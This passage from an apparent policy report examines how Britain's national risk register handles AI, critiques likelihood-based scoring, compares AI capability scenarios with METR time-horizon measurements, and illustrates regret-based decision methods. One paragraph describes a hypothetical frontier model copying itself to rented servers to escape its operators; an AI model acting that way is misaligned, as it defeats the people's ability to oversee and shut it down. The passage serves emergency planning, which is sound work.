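| 1 | Below 0.2% | Minor | About 1–8 |
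| 2 | 0.2–1% | Limited | About 9–40 |
| 3 | 1–5% | Moderate | About 41–200 |
| 4 | 5–25% | Significant | About 201–1,000 |
| 5 | Above 25% | Catastrophic | More than 1,000 |

Each likelihood band starts at about five times the level of the one below, and the bands for deaths widen in much the same way, so officials can plot a heatwave and a pandemic on the same grid. But the top impact band has no upper limit. On the 2020 figures, an accident that killed 1,100 people and a plague that killed 800,000 would both get the highest score for deaths. This hardly matters for most risks, because they could never kill 800,000 people. But a few could, including some that people fear from advanced AI, and the grid doesn't show how much deadlier they are than other risks in the top band.

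Officials estimate the chance of a malicious event, such as a cyber attack, over the next two years, and the chance of an accident or natural hazard over the next five, because, the UK Government says, malicious threats change much faster. As a result, two events that are equally likely in any given year can get different scores. Suppose an accident and an attack each have a steady 1.5% chance of happening in any year. The chance of at least one accident over five years is 1 − 0.985⁵, or 7.3%, which scores 4. The chance of at least one attack over two years is 1 − 0.985², or 3.0%, which scores 3. The score for an AI system bringing down part of the power grid could therefore depend on whether anyone intended it.

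The UK Government's *Fact Sheet 2* describes an early version of the National Security Risk Assessment that covered the next 20 years, but by 2019 the window had shrunk to two. According to the Royal Academy of Engineering, a short window may not give officials time to build defences against the risks they find, while a very long one makes it unclear who is responsible for acting.

The present five-year window reaches 2031, so it would cover an AI accident in any of the GO-Science scenarios for 2030. The two-year window for malicious events ends in 2028, before the more dramatic parts of those scenarios would happen.

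*Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) reports that the assessment also leaves out emerging risks with a likelihood below 1 in 100,000 a year. Some cut-off is necessary to keep the list finite, and this one would exclude AI only if officials thought an AI catastrophe almost impossible.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) collected expert estimates for 24 areas of AI risk. In 18 of them, experts saw at least a 10% chance of catastrophic harm within five years if current trends continued. Taken at face value, a 10% risk of this kind would sit in the same box of the British risk grid as a pandemic. Officials would be unwise to copy the figures across, because there is no record of such events to check them against, and the definition of catastrophe includes a loss of $100 billion, a far lower bar than the million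 deaths it also mentions. But even if the estimates were a thousand times too high, the risks would still be likely enough to include in the register.

### AI as a chronic risk

AI is missing from the grid because the government classifies it as a chronic risk, along with climate change and resistance to antibiotics. An acute risk is a sudden event with a beginning and an end, such as a flood, while a chronic risk erodes the economy, security or way of life over many years. The UK Government's *Chronic risks analysis* (2025) covers 26 chronic risks separately.

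The separation had a practical reason and did not mean that officials were ignoring AI. The Royal Academy of Engineering had recommended that they assess chronic risks through a separate but linked process, because it is hard to write a worst-case scenario for something that isn't an event. That reasoning suits some effects of AI, such as a slow decline in trust or a steady loss of office jobs, but not a sudden AI emergency. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, criticised the 2023 register for leaving AI out of its acute risks even though it described AI as a possible cause of both chronic and acute risks.

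The link between the two lists has since become more formal, and departments must now show how chronic risks worsen the acute ones they are responsible for. The 2026 guide notes that AI can automate cyber attacks and make them easier to launch. Defence Online (2026) reports that the July 2026 edition added seven risks, including cyber attacks on water and police systems and interference in the democratic process. AI could make several of these worse, but officials define each risk by what is damaged, and they have added no scenario in which an AI system acts outside its operators' control.

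Mengesha and colleagues argue that the register therefore excludes the kind of emergency that is hardest to foresee. They imagine an unreleased frontier model that copies itself to rented servers. Someone would have to notice, and a department would have to take charge and have the legal power to get the servers shut down. For a risk in the register, the lead department is supposed to work out these arrangements beforehand. An event without an entry has no lead department to do this, unless it resembles a listed risk.

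### Pandemic planning before COVID-19

Adding AI to the risk register might not solve the problem. Before 2020, Britain had a pandemic at the top of its register and still prepared badly for Covid-19.

The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 1 report* traces how this happened. From 2005 until the eve of COVID-19, officials consistently rated pandemic influenza as the country's most serious civil emergency risk. When Matt Hancock became health secretary in 2018, a briefing note put the annual chance of a flu pandemic at 3%, based on three pandemics in the twentieth century, and the worst case at 750,000 deaths. The ranking was defensible, because experts across the Western world agreed that influenza was the greatest threat of this type, and the Inquiry thinks it still is.

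The trouble lay in the scenarios underneath it. In 2019 officials had two worst cases for human infectious disease:

| Scenario in the 2019 assessment | Deaths | People ill or injured |
|---|---|---|
| Pandemic influenza | 820,000 | 32.8 million |
| Other emerging infectious disease | 200 | 2,000 |

COVID-19 fitted neither scenario, because it was a new disease other than influenza and it spread through the whole population. The health department based the second scenario solely on the SARS outbreak of 2002–03, although an expert committee had advised that another new infectious disease was likely and that it could not estimate likelihood or impact beyond that. Planners had to enter a number on the form, and once they had one, the committee's warning was no longer visible. The assessment made a new disease other than flu look like a problem for a few specialist hospital wards.

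The two scenarios also made opposite assumptions about what the government could do. The influenza scenario left out countermeasures because their effect would depend on the virus, so officials planned to cope with mass illness and gave little thought to preventing it. The scenario for other diseases assumed that basic contact tracing would bring the outbreak under control, so nobody worked out how to trace contacts for a disease that infected millions. Sir Mark Walport, the government's chief scientific adviser, wrote to the prime minister in 2013 that officials used the assessment unevenly in decisions about prevention, and he raised the point twice more in 2014.

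Some of the reassurance in the documents was unfounded. Assessments between 2008 and 2019 repeatedly stated that the health department had a national plan for SARS. The Inquiry asked for the plan, received only internal plans from two health agencies, and was not satisfied that a UK-wide plan had ever existed. Outsiders also missed the weakness. *Building National Resilience*, a paper from the risk managers' association Airmic, notes that a 2019 international index ranked Britain among the countries best prepared for a pandemic, ahead of Japan and South Korea.

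Officials had also not fully assessed the risks of their own response. Lockdown contributed to a 25% fall in Britain's economic output between February and April 2020, and a government board admitted in 2022 that its pandemic assessments still lacked a full analysis of such measures. Sir Patrick Vallance, Walport's successor, had warned in July 2019 that the method did not adequately capture how one risk can set off another. The same gap could matter for AI, because a government that ordered the shutdown of a model hospitals and banks relied on could cause serious damage by doing so.

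Katharine Hammond, who ran the secretariat that produced the assessments, defended the system to the Inquiry. She said it was unreasonable to expect officials to plan for everything, and that the assessment was meant to identify general capabilities that the government could adapt quickly. Writing several pandemic scenarios would have required more staff than the secretariat had. Her argument has some merit, since the 2019 assessment covered more than 130 risks, and three scenarios for each would have meant about 400.

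Still, officials could have seen the gap in this case without 400 scenarios, by adding one more for the risk they already ranked first. The Inquiry rejected some witnesses' claim that COVID-19 was a "black swan", an event nobody could reasonably have foreseen, because SARS and a related disease, MERS, had already shown that a coronavirus could cause a dangerous outbreak.

Anyone who adds AI to the register will have less evidence than the pandemic planners had. The planners based their estimate of 3% a year on only three events in a century, and there has been no AI catastrophe to count. If the register includes a single AI scenario, such as a cyber attack that uses a frontier model, officials could also feel ready for AI emergencies in general when they have prepared only for that one.

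### Should likelihood decide the order?

The Royal Academy of Engineering made 13 recommendations to the government in 2021, two of which directly address the pandemic failure. It said that departments should develop a range of scenarios for each risk, and that likelihood should no longer be the main basis for setting priorities, because officials cannot estimate it with much confidence for many risks. The academy wanted decisions to depend on how bad an event would be and how well prepared the country was. Its most radical proposal was to try a new grid with preparedness in place of likelihood.

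The UK Covid-19 Inquiry agreed that likelihood should carry less weight. Sir Oliver Letwin, a former minister for government policy, told it that focusing on likelihood was a mistake because some very unlikely events would have huge effects if they occurred. The Inquiry's *Chair's statement* (2024) includes a new approach to risk assessment, covering a wider range of risks, among its central recommendations.

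Ranking also has defenders, who argue mainly that a government cannot afford to prepare for every disaster somebody can imagine. If officials considered only how bad an event would be, they would always fund the most frightening story, and a department that wanted a larger budget would have every reason to tell one. An estimate of likelihood gives the finance ministry something to challenge. Without one, precautions may also be poorly chosen. GAO, the US audit office, examined federal agencies' assessments of AI risk in different sectors of the economy and found that none measured both the harm and its probability. Since the agencies had not worked out how serious each risk was, none had fully matched its precautions to its risks.

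The two sides may be thinking of different risks. The academy accepted that likelihood estimates are more reliable for events with a long history, such as floods. An official who ignored the odds of such events would waste money. But sensible people might put the chance of an AI system escaping its operators' control at either 0.5% or 5%, and choosing between those estimates would move the risk by one or two rows on the grid. It makes little sense to base the budget on that choice.

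A risk can also attract funding without a place on the register's grid. The AI Security Institute received £240 million in the 2025 Spending Review, which the UK Government reports as part of its AI action plan, a plan mainly about growth. But the institute's work does not settle who would do what in an emergency, which is the question a register is supposed to prompt.

### The National Capabilities Assessment

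Since 2025, Britain has supplemented the ranking with a check on whether the government could cope. The Cabinet Office's *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (2026), a progress report on a July 2025 strategy, describes this check, the National Capabilities Assessment, as an internal review of the government's preparedness. Officials take the reasonable worst-case scenarios, as detailed in a set of national planning assumptions, and assess whether each of 23 response capabilities would be good enough. Each capability is a specific thing the government must be able to do in a crisis, such as moving people out of danger.

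In 2026, for the first time, a dedicated team challenged the risk assessment's conclusions, with support from GO-Science. This practice, called red-teaming, could have helped before COVID-19, when editions of the assessment cited a SARS plan that the Inquiry could not find. The Cabinet Office says the exercise produced "systemic findings" that the government is now addressing, but it does not describe them, so outsiders cannot judge how serious the weaknesses are.

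Officials have run similar checks locally, beginning with a pilot in September 2024 on topics including evacuation and shelter. Later rounds included cyber attacks, telecommunications and the loss of water supplies. The Cabinet Office also plans to have independent panels examine preparations for the largest emergencies, and tested the idea in December 2025.

Preparing for a consequence whatever its cause suits AI better than ranking risks does in one respect, because the government doesn't need to know which cause is most likely. For example, it must be able to restore power after a blackout whether a storm, a foreign state or a faulty AI system caused it. The UK Government makes a similar argument for preparing for the consequences that many risks share.

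But the assessment uses scenarios from the same system as the register, so it can have the same gaps. A review of 23 capabilities against floods, pandemics and cyber attacks may show that Britain can supply bottled water to a city, but it won't show whether anyone can order a cloud company to disconnect a model. To test that, planners would first have to add AI emergencies that require such an order to the scenarios.

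The Cabinet Office is reviewing how it carries out the National Security Risk Assessment, including whether to use several scenarios for a risk, and will apply the lessons starting in 2027. The Royal Academy of Engineering recommended using several scenarios in 2021.

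## How well have the official scenarios held up, and should they state probabilities?

Writing several scenarios helps only if the range is wide enough to include what happens. Nobody can score a scenario for 2030 in 2026, but a range can fail early if events pass its lower end. The British and OECD scenarios for AI are now old enough to be tested this way.

### What became of the 2023 scenarios

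GO-Science wrote its first scenarios in autumn 2023, dated the report January 2024 and published it in April 2025, when much of the evidence was about 18 months old. It had warned that parts might soon go out of date. An annex to the 2026 edition pairs each old scenario with its closest successor.

| 2023 scenario | AI in 2030 | Closest 2026 scenario | Main changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Disappoints | Somewhat better than in the early 2020s; investors lose interest | Slow Burn | More on new uses for existing AI; adoption cut from 2 to 1 |
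| AI Wild West | Many moderately capable systems, with more tools made for malicious use | Open Frontier | Capability cut from 3 to 1; more on the benefits |
| AI Disrupts the Workforce | Capable narrow systems start to replace workers | Transformation Economy | Adoption raised from 3 to 5 |
| Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge | Highly capable general systems spread quickly and may be impossible to test fully | Take-Off | Safety cut from 4 to 1; cooperation cut from 2 to 1 |
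| Unpredictable Advanced AI | Capable but unpredictable open models cause serious harm | Take-Off, which absorbed it | Augmented Growth took its place in the set |

The AI Disappoints scenario has held up worst. It assumed that AI would improve more slowly than many people expected and that investors would be looking for the next big development. GO-Science reports that the largest technology firms more than doubled their capital spending between 2023 and 2025, and that ChatGPT's weekly users rose from roughly 200 million in mid-2024 to around 800 million in late 2025. The annex now describes AI as "unlikely to conclusively disappoint". Investors could still lose money by 2030, and Slow Burn includes a market correction in 2028, but the modest AI capabilities in the original scenario are already out of date.

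The change to the AI Wild West scenario suggests the same thing. The 2023 version described "moderately capable" systems and had a middling capability score of 3. The new version scores 1, the lowest score, because GO-Science now wants it to represent a slowdown. The two scales differ, so the scores can't be compared directly, but officials clearly raised their idea of what slow progress would look like.

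The kind of AI that replaces workers also changed between the two scenarios. In the 2023 scenario, companies automate jobs with narrow systems, each built for a limited range of tasks. In Transformation Economy, general-purpose systems can do most of what a remote worker does.

The broader findings of 2023 have held up better, as officials judged the industry's structure more accurately than the pace of the technology. GO-Science expected a few large companies to dominate frontier AI for the next few years, thought highly capable open models could emerge, and warned that general systems would become hard to evaluate. All three describe 2026 fairly well. By June 2026, GO-Science estimated that open models were matching the ability of closed ones after around three months.

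### Time horizons since March 2025

The newer scenarios are easier to test because GO-Science and the OECD drew on measurements that METR has continued to make. The table gives 50% time horizons on the same set of 228 tasks, most of them software tasks. The first three rows come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), and the last comes from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* by the forecaster Ajeya Cotra (2026).

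| Model | 50% horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (early 2025) | 1 hour | 0.5–1.8 hours |
| GPT-5 | 3.6 hours | 2–8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 2.8–12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | About 12 hours | 5.3–66 hours |

Both official reports cite a doubling time of about seven months, but the figures in the table imply about three. Going from 1 hour to 12 takes about 3.6 doublings (log₂ 12), and this happened in the 11 months from March 2025 to February 2026. Even if the true figure for Opus 4.6 was at the bottom of its interval, each doubling took less than five months.

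The seven-month figure is correct as an average since 2019. But in January 2026 METR also published doubling times of 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for those since 2024. The OECD team had stopped collecting evidence in October 2025. GO-Science published in June, and according to its introduction, the horizon grew from about 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026. That growth also implies a doubling roughly every three months, although an annex gives seven months.

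In November 2026 Kinniment and colleagues reported a doubling time of about 3.6 months, and horizons of up to 27 hours for public models. The 27 hours comes from a newer and harder set of tasks than February's 12 hours, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. Calculating a doubling time from them would give nearly eight months and make it look, wrongly, as if progress had slowed sharply.

METR needed the new set of tasks because the best models could already do almost everything in the old one. The tasks used in the original calculation mostly took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026). The new tasks include far longer and more open-ended work, according to Newsroom America. A model with a 27-hour horizon on the new tasks might have a longer one on the old tasks, but the old tasks can no longer measure it.

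Even a modest change of tasks can change the results. When METR enlarged its set from 170 tasks to 228, GPT-5's horizon rose by 55% and that of one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%. METR had also timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks thought to take eight hours or more, and estimated the times for the rest. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated the figures to allow for uncertainty about human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time could still be affected if METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, which has not been tested.

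Planners can therefore trust the growth rate more than any particular estimate of how long a task AI can do. This is a problem for scenarios, which tend to describe AI by task length, such as a month of work.

The growth is also concentrated in certain fields. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found a speed-up on three measures, mostly of programming and mathematics, where developers can check answers automatically and so train models more easily. It cautions that progress may not have accelerated as much in other kinds of work. For driving, Hobbs and colleagues cite a doubling time of 20 months. According to Naam, OpenAI's measure of how its own staff use AI grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than the popular extrapolations predicted.

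### The OECD's range against the measurements

Hobbs and colleagues published their software projections at a 50% success rate and drew a chart for 80%. The 80% rate matters more to a government, which could seldom rely on a system that fails half the time. GPT-5, their starting point, could do 26-minute tasks at 80%. Applying the same growth rules to GPT-5's horizons at both rates gives the following horizons for mid-2030, counting each day as 24 hours.

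| OECD class | 50% success | 80% success |
|---|---|---|
| Progress Stalls | 4 hours | 52 minutes |
| Progress Slows | 2 days | 7–11 hours |
| Progress Continues | 24 days | 4.6 days |
| Progress Accelerates | Over a month | Over a month |

In the Progress Continues scenario, eight doublings turn 26 minutes into 26 × 2⁸ = 6,656 minutes, or about 14 eight-hour working days. The figure at 50% success was 73 working days, so requiring higher reliability shortens the longest task AI could do by about four-fifths. The range for Progress Slows depends on whether one counts the unfinished fifth doubling.

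The software figure for the Progress Stalls scenario was already out of date when the OECD published the paper in February 2026. The scenario projected 4 hours in 2030, but METR's estimate that month was 12 hours. The lower bound of METR's confidence interval, 5.3 hours, was also above the projection.

AI progress may soon exceed the Progress Slows scenario. The scenario's horizon of two days is less than one doubling from November's 27 hours, so the best models would reach it around February 2027 at the recent pace or May 2027 at the old one. Both dates are about three years earlier than in the scenario. They assume that horizons on the two task sets are comparable. They are not, but the newer tasks are harder, so the assumption probably makes the dates too late.

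The projections are also sensitive to their starting point. Hobbs and colleagues used 137 minutes for GPT-5 at 50% success, although elsewhere they give 217, probably a slip for 2 hours and 17 minutes. METR later changed its test tasks and raised GPT-5's figure to 214 minutes. Eight doublings from there, the middle of the projected range, lead to 38 days, which is past the OECD team's one-month limit.

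AI progress could still stop next year, though at a higher level than the OECD described. The OECD also considered more than software, and rapid gains in coding are not evidence against a stall in robotics.

### Have events overtaken the lowest scenarios?

GO-Science's slowest trajectory assumes more progress. In it, the AI of 2030 outperforms experts at work a computer can check, and completes tasks of this kind that would take an experienced person days. AI has already reached that task length at a 50% success rate, since 27 hours is more than three working days.

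It is harder to tell whether the trajectory as a whole is still plausible. Progress in it slows only after 2028. If horizons doubled every seven months from November 2026 until the end of 2028, they would reach about 320 hours, or eight weeks of work, which belongs in the middle trajectory. But GO-Science does not state a success rate, and GPT-5's horizon at 80% success was about a fifth of its horizon at 50%. At that ratio, a horizon of 320 hours at 50% success would be about 60 hours at 80%, which is still a matter of days. So if the old trend lasts until the end of 2028, the trajectory is plausible at an 80% success rate but not at 50%.

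Recent mathematics challenges the two slow British scenarios more directly. In both, AI is still poor at producing novel insights in 2030, but November's proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open since 1859, seems clearly novel.

The obvious reply is that mathematics is checkable, and GO-Science expected AI to be strong in checkable fields even if progress slowed. Its glossary lists "certain parts of mathematics" among them. The OECD paper comes even closer to anticipating this. In one variant of its Progress Stalls scenario, called AI as a Narrow Tool, AI gets better at proving theorems and writing code but cannot apply that skill to other problems.

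The reply is partly right. A computer can check every line of a proof, which gives developers a clear signal to train on, and no such signal exists for good foreign policy. Human involvement also matters, because GO-Science defines the bottom of its capability scale by whether AI can drive breakthroughs autonomously, and a mathematician's work with Claude does not settle that.

But the ease of checking proofs, which helps to explain how AI became good at mathematics, does not make the ideas in them any less original. GO-Science also seems not to have expected AI to become this good at mathematics in a slowdown. It gives software engineering, cybersecurity and optimisation as examples of checkable fields in its slowest trajectory, and adds mathematics only in the middle one. In Progress Stalls, Hobbs and colleagues described AI that could do some university-level mathematics, which is far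 below what AI can do now.

The lowest scenarios have become too pessimistic about AI in mathematics and software, but remain believable for other work. Models in METR's November tests did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America. The time horizons do not show that AI can negotiate, set goals or retain what it learns on the job, all of which the slow British scenarios leave to people. A ministry could still use Slow Burn to plan for schools or social care, but it would be unwise to use it for cyber security without first raising the scenario's assumed level of AI capability.

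### The case against stating probabilities

Some scenarios have held up better than others, but neither body said how likely each one was, so readers cannot tell how much this should have surprised the authors. The experts Hobbs and colleagues interviewed disagreed widely and had little confidence in their own predictions.

A single probability would hide disagreement among experts. If half a panel put the chance of human-level AI by 2030 at 5% and the other half at 65%, the average of 35% would match nobody's view, and an official who saw only the average might think the experts had agreed on it. Over time, people also tend to use numbers without their caveats, as happened with Britain's pandemic planning.

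There is also a technical objection to stating probabilities, which should add up to 100% across a set of outcomes that do not overlap and leave nothing out. The British scenarios are not meant to be such a set, since GO-Science says the real future will include elements of each. Each added detail also makes a scenario less likely. If each of a scenario's six scores had an even chance of being right, independently of the others, the chance that all six were right would be 1 in 64, or 1.6%. A minister told that Take-Off had a 1.6% chance might ignore the scenario, but the minister would need to know the chance of AI that outperforms experts, whatever happened to jobs or diplomacy.

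### The case for stating them

The main argument for stating probabilities is that officials cannot set priorities without some idea of the odds. If the scenarios don't include probabilities, officials will supply their own, as the health department did when it dropped two of the five scenarios, and those assumptions are harder to challenge than published figures.

Even the number of scenarios can suggest odds. Someone who treats the five British scenarios as equally likely gives slow progress a 40% chance, continued progress 40% and a take-off 20%. The same person reading the OECD paper would give each of its four classes 25%, including a plateau, which the British set leaves out. Neither body chose these numbers, but a busy reader could easily end up with them.

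The reports also express judgements of likelihood in words. GO-Science describes the level of adoption in Slow Burn as the lowest plausible, which implies that anything lower has a small probability. Readers of the OECD team's summary of its interviews have to guess how much weight the experts put on each class.

The technical objection to stating probabilities is weaker for the OECD's scenarios than for GO-Science's. In the OECD's scenarios, progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. These cover most of what could happen to a single trend, and they barely overlap if someone defines the boundaries, so experts could reasonably assign them probabilities that add up to 100%.

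### How well have AI forecasters done?

The usefulness of probabilities depends partly on whether anyone can estimate them well. The best-known test is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022 with subject specialists and "superforecasters", people who had been unusually accurate in earlier tournaments. The superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the specialists gave it 8.6%. AI reached that standard in July 2025.

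A common way to grade such forecasts is the Brier score, (*p* − *o*)², where *p* is the stated probability and *o* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. The superforecasters' figure scores 0.95 and the specialists' 0.84, while a forecast of 50% would have scored 0.25.

One miss proves little, because events with a 2.3% chance should happen about once in 43 times. But the misses were in the same direction: both groups expected slower progress than occurred, and the superforecasters, who had the best general forecasting records, were further off than the specialists. For example, superforecasters gave a 9.3% chance, and specialists 21.4%, that AI would achieve the result it reached by mid-2025 on MATH, a standard set of competition problems.

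Individual forecasters have had similar trouble. In January 2026 Cotra predicted METR's longest 50% horizon at the end of the year, giving a median of 24 hours and a 60% chance of a figure between 15 and 40. Roughly following the seven-month trend would have implied a little under 20 hours. By March, after Opus 4.6's 12-hour result, Cotra thought the forecast was much too conservative. METR's November figure of 27 hours looks close to the original median, but the tasks had changed in the meantime, so we can't use it to tell whether Cotra was right in January or in March.

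Other forecasts have changed a lot in a short time. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast when a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than on the best human ones. In August, the forecaster who expected this soonest gave it a 50% chance of happening before 2029. In November, after METR estimated that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed, all of them thought it would probably happen during 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown.

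Sceptics can fairly question the value of stating probabilities if a single assessment moves the forecast date by a year or more, especially when METR itself was so unsure how to interpret the evidence. Analysts also disagree about how actual progress compares with *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario of very fast progress. Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI's contribution to research is five months ahead of the scenario. Eleven days later, Naam argued that the tasks AI could complete with 80% success were more than 100 times as long in the scenario as in OpenAI's and Google's data on real work, which would make the scenario far too fast on that measure.

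This record is a good reason to distrust any single number, but it doesn't justify publishing none. The tournament's organisers could show that superforecasters had underestimated AI because the superforecasters had given figures. GO-Science also appears to have underestimated AI in 2023, at least at the bottom of its range, but readers have to infer this from changes listed in an annex.

A sensible compromise would be to give probabilities for a few measurable parts of the scenarios and leave them out of the narratives. For example, GO-Science could ask its experts how likely it is that AI will be able to complete month-long software projects with an 80% success rate by the end of 2030, and publish every answer instead of an average. The answers would show how much the experts disagreed, and in 2031 anyone could compare each one with what had happened.

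## How can a government choose what to prepare when it cannot rank the futures?

Even with a published range of expert forecasts, ministers would have to decide what to prepare. If one adviser puts the chance of a rapid take-off in AI by 2030 at 5% and another puts it at 65%, neither can prove the other wrong before the budget is due. Researchers who study deep uncertainty suggest looking for a robust option, which does acceptably well across many futures even though it may not be the best in any of them.

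### Testing plans instead of predicting

Policy analysts usually gather evidence, settle on the most likely future, and recommend whatever does best in it. Lempert, Popper and colleagues (2013), in *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions*, call this "predict-then-act" and think it works well when forecasts are accurate and nobody disputes them. Otherwise it tends to go wrong, either because people argue about the forecast and never get to the plan, or because they accept the forecast and choose a plan that fails when events turn out differently.

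Analysts can instead start with a plan, as in GO-Science's stress tests, but use a computer model to test it under hundreds or thousands of different assumptions. They then look for what the failures have in common. People who disagree about the future can still agree that a plan fails under certain conditions, and discuss whether to guard against them.

A debate in the US Congress shows the difference this can make. After the September 2001 attacks, insurers stopped covering commercial buildings against terrorism, so in 2002 Congress promised to bear part of the losses from very large attacks. When the law came up for renewal in 2007, members wanted to know whether it saved taxpayers money. That depended partly on how much a future Congress would pay uninsured owners after an attack. The Congressional Budget Office and the Treasury assumed that Congress would pay them nothing, and concluded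 that the law would be costly.

Researchers at RAND instead ran a model with thousands of combinations of 17 uncertain factors. The two that mattered most were the chance of an attack causing more than $40 billion in losses and the share of uninsured losses that Congress would cover. The law saved money over a wide range of both. According to Lempert and colleagues, the two agencies would have reached the opposite conclusion if they had assumed almost any other level of compensation for uninsured losses. Congress renewed the law, though it might have done so without the study.

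### Robust Decision Making, step by step

RAND's method is called Robust Decision Making. *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (Lempert, Popper and Bankes, 2003) demonstrates it on the question of how the world should balance economic growth and pollution over the twenty-first century. The model was too simple to produce real policy advice, but the book includes the false starts and shows how each one led to the next idea.

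They began by sorting the problem into four parts:

- the actions that decision-makers could take;
- the uncertain factors outside their control;
- the relationships that connect actions and uncertainties to results;
- the measures people would use to judge those results.

For a ministry preparing for AI, the actions might include hiring people to test models, and the pace of AI progress would be one of the uncertainties. The relationships would include how much harm a testing team prevents. The measures could be lives, money or public trust, and people may disagree about which matters most.

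Next they needed a way to score each strategy in each future, and they used regret, which is how much worse an option turns out than the best option for the future that occurs. For strategy *j* in future *f*,

Regret(*j*, *f*) = max Performance(*j*′, *f*) − Performance(*j*, *f*),

where *j*′ runs through all the strategies under consideration. The best strategy for a given future has a regret of zero there. Lempert and colleagues call a strategy robust if its regret is small over a wide range of futures and under the different measures that people care about.

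They first tested 16 fixed strategies, each of which sped up the shift to cleaner economic activity by a set amount. A slight speed-up did well on a measure of living standards in rich countries. But on a worldwide measure that included the environment, it did very badly in futures where the economy grew faster than it became cleaner. A crash effort worked in those futures but wasted money in futures where the problem would largely have gone away without it. All 16 strategies failed badly on at least one measure in many futures.

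The team then tried a strategy with a target, under which governments would do whatever was necessary to stop emissions intensity from rising after 2010. This did better, so they used a computer to search for the future in which it did worst. In that future, reducing pollution in developing countries cost about ten times as much as it had historically, and meeting the target ruined their economies. The next version, called Safety Valve, kept the target but relaxed it whenever the annual cost passed 1% of economic output.

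Safety Valve still failed in 51 of the 2,278 futures they generated. Only at this point did they bring in probabilities, and they did so without estimating any. They asked how likely the 51 bad futures would have to be before another strategy became the better bet. The answer was that each would have to be nearly ten times as likely as each of the other 2,227. At exactly ten times, the bad futures would have a combined probability of

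(10 × 51) / (10 × 51 + 2,227) = 19%,

compared with 2% if every future were equally likely. A decision-maker therefore doesn't need to estimate the probability precisely, and only has to judge whether it is above or below roughly 19%. The result also depends on what the model leaves out. When the team allowed for an unexpected leap in clean technology, the bad futures had to be only about five times as likely as the others.

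RAND later used the method with a water agency in Southern California, whose 25-year plan took no account of climate change. The plan cost far more than expected in 120 of the 200 futures modeled. It was vulnerable only when three conditions occurred together: less rain, less of it soaking into the ground, and a larger climate effect on imported water than the agency had expected. The agency added recycling and storage to the plan and arranged to review it regularly, which reduced the number of failures from 120 to 25.

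Those 25 failures come from a model, and nobody yet knows how the plan will have performed by 2030. Mogensen and Thorstad (2022) point out that this is a general problem in *Tough enough?*, a philosophical study of the method. Researchers developed Robust Decision Making around 2000 for decisions that play out over decades, so there is little evidence that it leads to better long-run results. The case for using it rests mainly on the argument that a plan that is ideal for one's best guess may be disastrous if the guess is wrong.

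### A worked example

An invented example shows how regret works. A government is deciding how much to prepare for AI emergencies. It can wait, build core capacity (a testing team, a lead department and a set of emergency powers), or pay for a full programme that also includes backup systems for essential services. AI progress may be slow, continue at its present pace, or accelerate sharply. The table shows the cost of each choice in each future, in billions of pounds, including money spent and harm suffered, with the regret in brackets.

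| Option | Slow | Continuing | Take-off | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 (0) | 4 (1) | 20 (14) | 14 |
| Core capacity | 2 (2) | 3 (0) | 10 (4) | 4 |
| Full programme | 7 (7) | 5 (2) | 6 (0) | 7 |

In a take-off, the full programme is the cheapest option, at 6, while waiting costs 20, so a government that had waited would have a regret of 20 − 6 = 14. Under the minimax regret rule, the government chooses the option whose largest regret is smallest. Here that is core capacity, with a largest regret of 4.

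Other reasonable rules give other answers. An optimistic government that compared only the best cases would wait, while a cautious one that compared only the worst cases would choose the full programme, which never costs more than 7. *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (2025), a review of methods in climate economics, finds that such worst-case rules are often too conservative. In this example, the cautious government would spend 7 in a slow future where it could have spent nothing.

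McPhail, Maier and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness Metrics*, found similar disagreements when they applied several such rules to water supply in Adelaide, a lake in Italy and flood protection on an imaginary river. A government can therefore call almost any choice "robust" unless it also says which rule it used and why.

A different approach, satisficing, is to set a standard and accept any option that meets it. *What Makes A Good Decision?* (Schwartz, Ben-Haim and Dacso, 2011) recommends a version for severe uncertainty called robust satisficing. The decision-maker first decides what outcome would be good enough, then looks for the option that achieves it under the widest set of circumstances. If the government can tolerate a cost of 10, both core capacity and the full programme pass in all three futures. If it can tolerate only 7, only the full programme does. The hard part is choosing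 the standard, which is a political judgement about how much loss the country should be prepared to bear.

The government can also check how much the choice depends on probabilities. Let *p* be the chance of a take-off, and split the remaining probability evenly between the slow and continuing futures. The expected costs are then

- waiting: 2 + 18*p*
- core capacity: 2.5 + 7.5*p*
- full programme: 6.

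Core capacity has the lowest expected cost when *p*, the chance of a take-off, is between about 5% and 47%. Two officials who put that chance at 10% and 40% could therefore agree to start hiring without settling their disagreement. If *p* is between 17% and 33%, core capacity has the lowest expected cost however the remaining probability is divided between the other two futures.

The advisers who said 5% and 65% are further apart. At 65% the full programme has the lowest expected cost, but core capacity costs only 1.4 more. At 5% core capacity is very slightly cheaper than waiting, and the full programme costs more than twice as much as either. Core capacity would be a sensible compromise, because neither adviser would consider it a serious mistake.

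### When one extreme case decides the answer

Minimax regret can make a decision depend on a single number, often the one that planners know least about. Suppose core capacity works less well in a take-off than the government thought, and costs 14 there instead of 10. Its largest regret rises to 8, and the rule now selects the full programme, however unlikely a take-off is. With a 10% chance of a take-off, the government would expect the full programme to cost 6 and core capacity only 3.65.

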